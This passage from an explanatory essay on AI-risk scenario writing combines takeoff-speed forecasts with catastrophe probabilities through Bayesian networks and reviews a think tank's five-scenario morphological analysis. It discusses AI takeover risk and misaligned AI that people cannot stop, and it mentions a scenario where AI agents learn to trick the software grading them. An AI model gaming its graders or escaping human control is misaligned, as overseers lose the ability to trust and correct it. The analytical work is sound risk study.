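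The most likely story can change even when the total risk changes little. Davidson's own forecast puts more probability than his ensemble on very short and very long takeoffs. Interpolating between his figures gives about a 29% chance of a takeoff under 1.2 years, 44% of one between 1.2 and 7.6 years, and 27% of a longer one. With the same risks, the total rises only to about 17%, but fast takeoffs now account for just over half of it. A writer who trusts Davidson's forecast more than his ensemble should therefore set the catastrophe in a fast takeoff.

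The network can also be used to update the probabilities after a warning sign. Suppose a new AI ability appears early in half of the fast takeoffs, a fifth of the middle ones and a tenth of the slow ones. If it does appear early, the probabilities of fast, middle and slow takeoffs change from 20%, 60% and 20% to about 42%, 50% and 8%, and the total risk rises from 16% to 20%.

Real estimates of the risk vary widely. Gan uses the AI Futures Project's illustrative figure of a 75% chance of catastrophe during an 18-month takeoff at full speed, but also cites a forecasting group's 25% for an AI takeover by 2100 and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, notes that such probabilities have little empirical support and recommends also using other ways of handling uncertainty. A writer can at least check which conclusions depend on the level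 of risk. Halving all three risks in the table halves the total to 8%, but 56% of catastrophes still happen in the middle range. The writer can therefore choose the branch from the relative risks alone, even if estimates of the total differ.

### How the connection can go wrong

**Counting the same uncertainty twice.** Carlsmith's 5% risk estimate already includes a 35% chance that nobody can build the AI by 2070. All the runs behind Davidson's takeoff percentiles reach full automation, so applying the 5% to them double-counts the uncertainty about whether that AI will be built. Removing the first premise raises the risk to 7.9%. That figure is also an average over fast and slow takeoffs, so a writer who raises it for fast ones has to lower it for slow ones. Keeping the proportions in the table gives risks of about 15%, 7.4% and 2.5%. These figures are approximate because the AI in Carlsmith's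 first premise needn't be able to do every cognitive task.

Treating dependent premises as independent can give the wrong joint probability. Suppose there is a 40% chance that AI is misaligned and a 40% chance that people couldn't stop a misaligned AI. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 16%. But an AI that is hard to align may also be hard to stop. If the second chance rises to 80% when AI is misaligned, the chance of both is 32%.

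**Mixing definitions of takeoff.** As *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) explains, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measures takeoff from human-level AI to superintelligence, and calls it slow if it takes decades or centuries. Davidson's measure ends roughly where Bostrom's begins, and Davidson's best guess is that superintelligence follows AGI in less than a year. A run could therefore have a ten-year takeoff by Davidson's definition and a few months' takeoff by Bostrom's. An expert who gives slow takeoffs a 5% risk may be thinking of a world that rarely appears in Davidson's ensemble. The AI Futures Project's 75% covers a third period, from full coding automation to TED-AI.

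**Leaving out the effect of risk on progress.** In the network above, takeoff duration affects the chance of catastrophe, but a rising chance of catastrophe never slows the takeoff. Real companies and governments might slow down if they saw the danger growing. If they turned half of the fast takeoffs into middle ones, and the risk in those cases fell to the middle level, the total chance of catastrophe would drop from 16% to 14.5%. The writer would also have to rerun the simulation, because slower AI progress means slower economic growth.

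A Bayesian network can't contain a loop, so a writer who wants danger and spending to affect each other has to give the variables dates. Visible danger in 2031 can then reduce spending in 2032, which affects the danger in 2033.

Gan's model includes part of the loop, because its ceiling on monthly risk can force a company to slow down. Safety research lowers the danger from every later AI. At full speed, takeoff lasts 18 months, and AI advances through the upper half of the model's capability range in the last three, which account for three quarters of the danger.

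In one policy Gan examines, the company spends the first 12 months entirely on safety research and then follows the original path a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so it can follow that path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and put the rest into safety. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8%, even if safety research is only 69% as productive as in Gan's central setting.

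That setting comes from the AI Futures Project's judgements, and nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. In the model, computing power also grows at the same rate under every rule, so the company can respond to danger by using its chips differently, but investors can't respond by buying fewer.

### Starting with politics and technology

A writer can also choose the main political and technical facts first and look for numbers afterwards. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) did this in *Advanced AI* for five scenarios that the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, published in July 2025. They used morphological analysis, a method of listing the possible states of several variables and examining their combinations.

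The team began with 25 variables and kept nine that it considered important for decisions and reasonably independent of one another. It turned each into a yes-or-no question:

- Can AI agents reliably do common office tasks of more than five steps?
- Can AI make AI research at least three times as fast?
- Do safeguards prevent large-scale misuse?
- Does anyone know how to align AI that is too capable for people to check?
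- Is America less than a year ahead of China?
- Is one developer at least a year ahead of all others?
- Is there a publicly available AI model trained with more than 10²⁷ FLOP?
- Have America and China both launched huge projects to win an AI race?
- Have at least 20 countries and regions, including America, China and the EU, agreed to binding limits on AI development?

Nine such questions have 512 combinations of answers. The team discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, mostly by looking at two or three answers at a time, and sorted the rest into about ten types. The five published scenarios differ mainly in how fast AI improves and how many developers control it.

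A GATE or FTM run can help with only a few of these questions, such as how fast AI research advances and how large training runs become. The rest concern safeguards, alignment, rivalry and treaties, which those models leave out. The scenarios also allow for technical failure. In *The Plateau*, developers run out of high-quality data and AI agents learn to trick the software that grades them. Neither GATE nor the FTM includes a data shortage as a limit on progress.

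*The Plateau* has two endings. In the darker one, researchers remove the safeguards from a freely available AI in December 2027. Automated hacking spreads, people protest in major capitals, and governments ban the publication of large AI models. A simulation run can't produce any of these events. The sequence gives the ban a clear cause.

The method's drawback is that it doesn't preserve quantities. Leads of 11 and 13 months get opposite answers, while research that is three times as fast gets the same answer as research that is 30 times as fast. No equation links the dates, so a writer who delays an event by two years can't calculate what else should change.

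The choice of combinations also depends heavily on judgement, as the Centre for Future Generations acknowledges. It ruled out an arms race in a world where AI hasn't yet sped up research threefold, which removes a quarter of the 512 combinations. But governments could start a race because they expect that speed-up. The Centre also left out worlds with powerful public AI models and no large-scale misuse because they mattered less for policy, rather than because they were unlikely. Readers therefore can't assume that the five scenarios are equally likely or that they cover most of what could happen.

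It seems best for the writer to choose a combination of answers for the plot, then use a run to date the ones that involve speed. In METR's simple model, research goes three times as fast when AI does two thirds of it, so the second answer changes to yes in the year a run passes that share.

Adding probabilities also lets the writer update the scenarios in response to news. In *The Plateau*, AI progress has levelled off by late 2026, whereas METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical pace. The published scenarios have no probabilities to update. If a writer had given each of the five a 20% chance and thought METR's finding was one-fifth as likely in *The Plateau* as in each of the others, the probability of *The Plateau* would fall to about 5% and the other four would rise to about 24% each.
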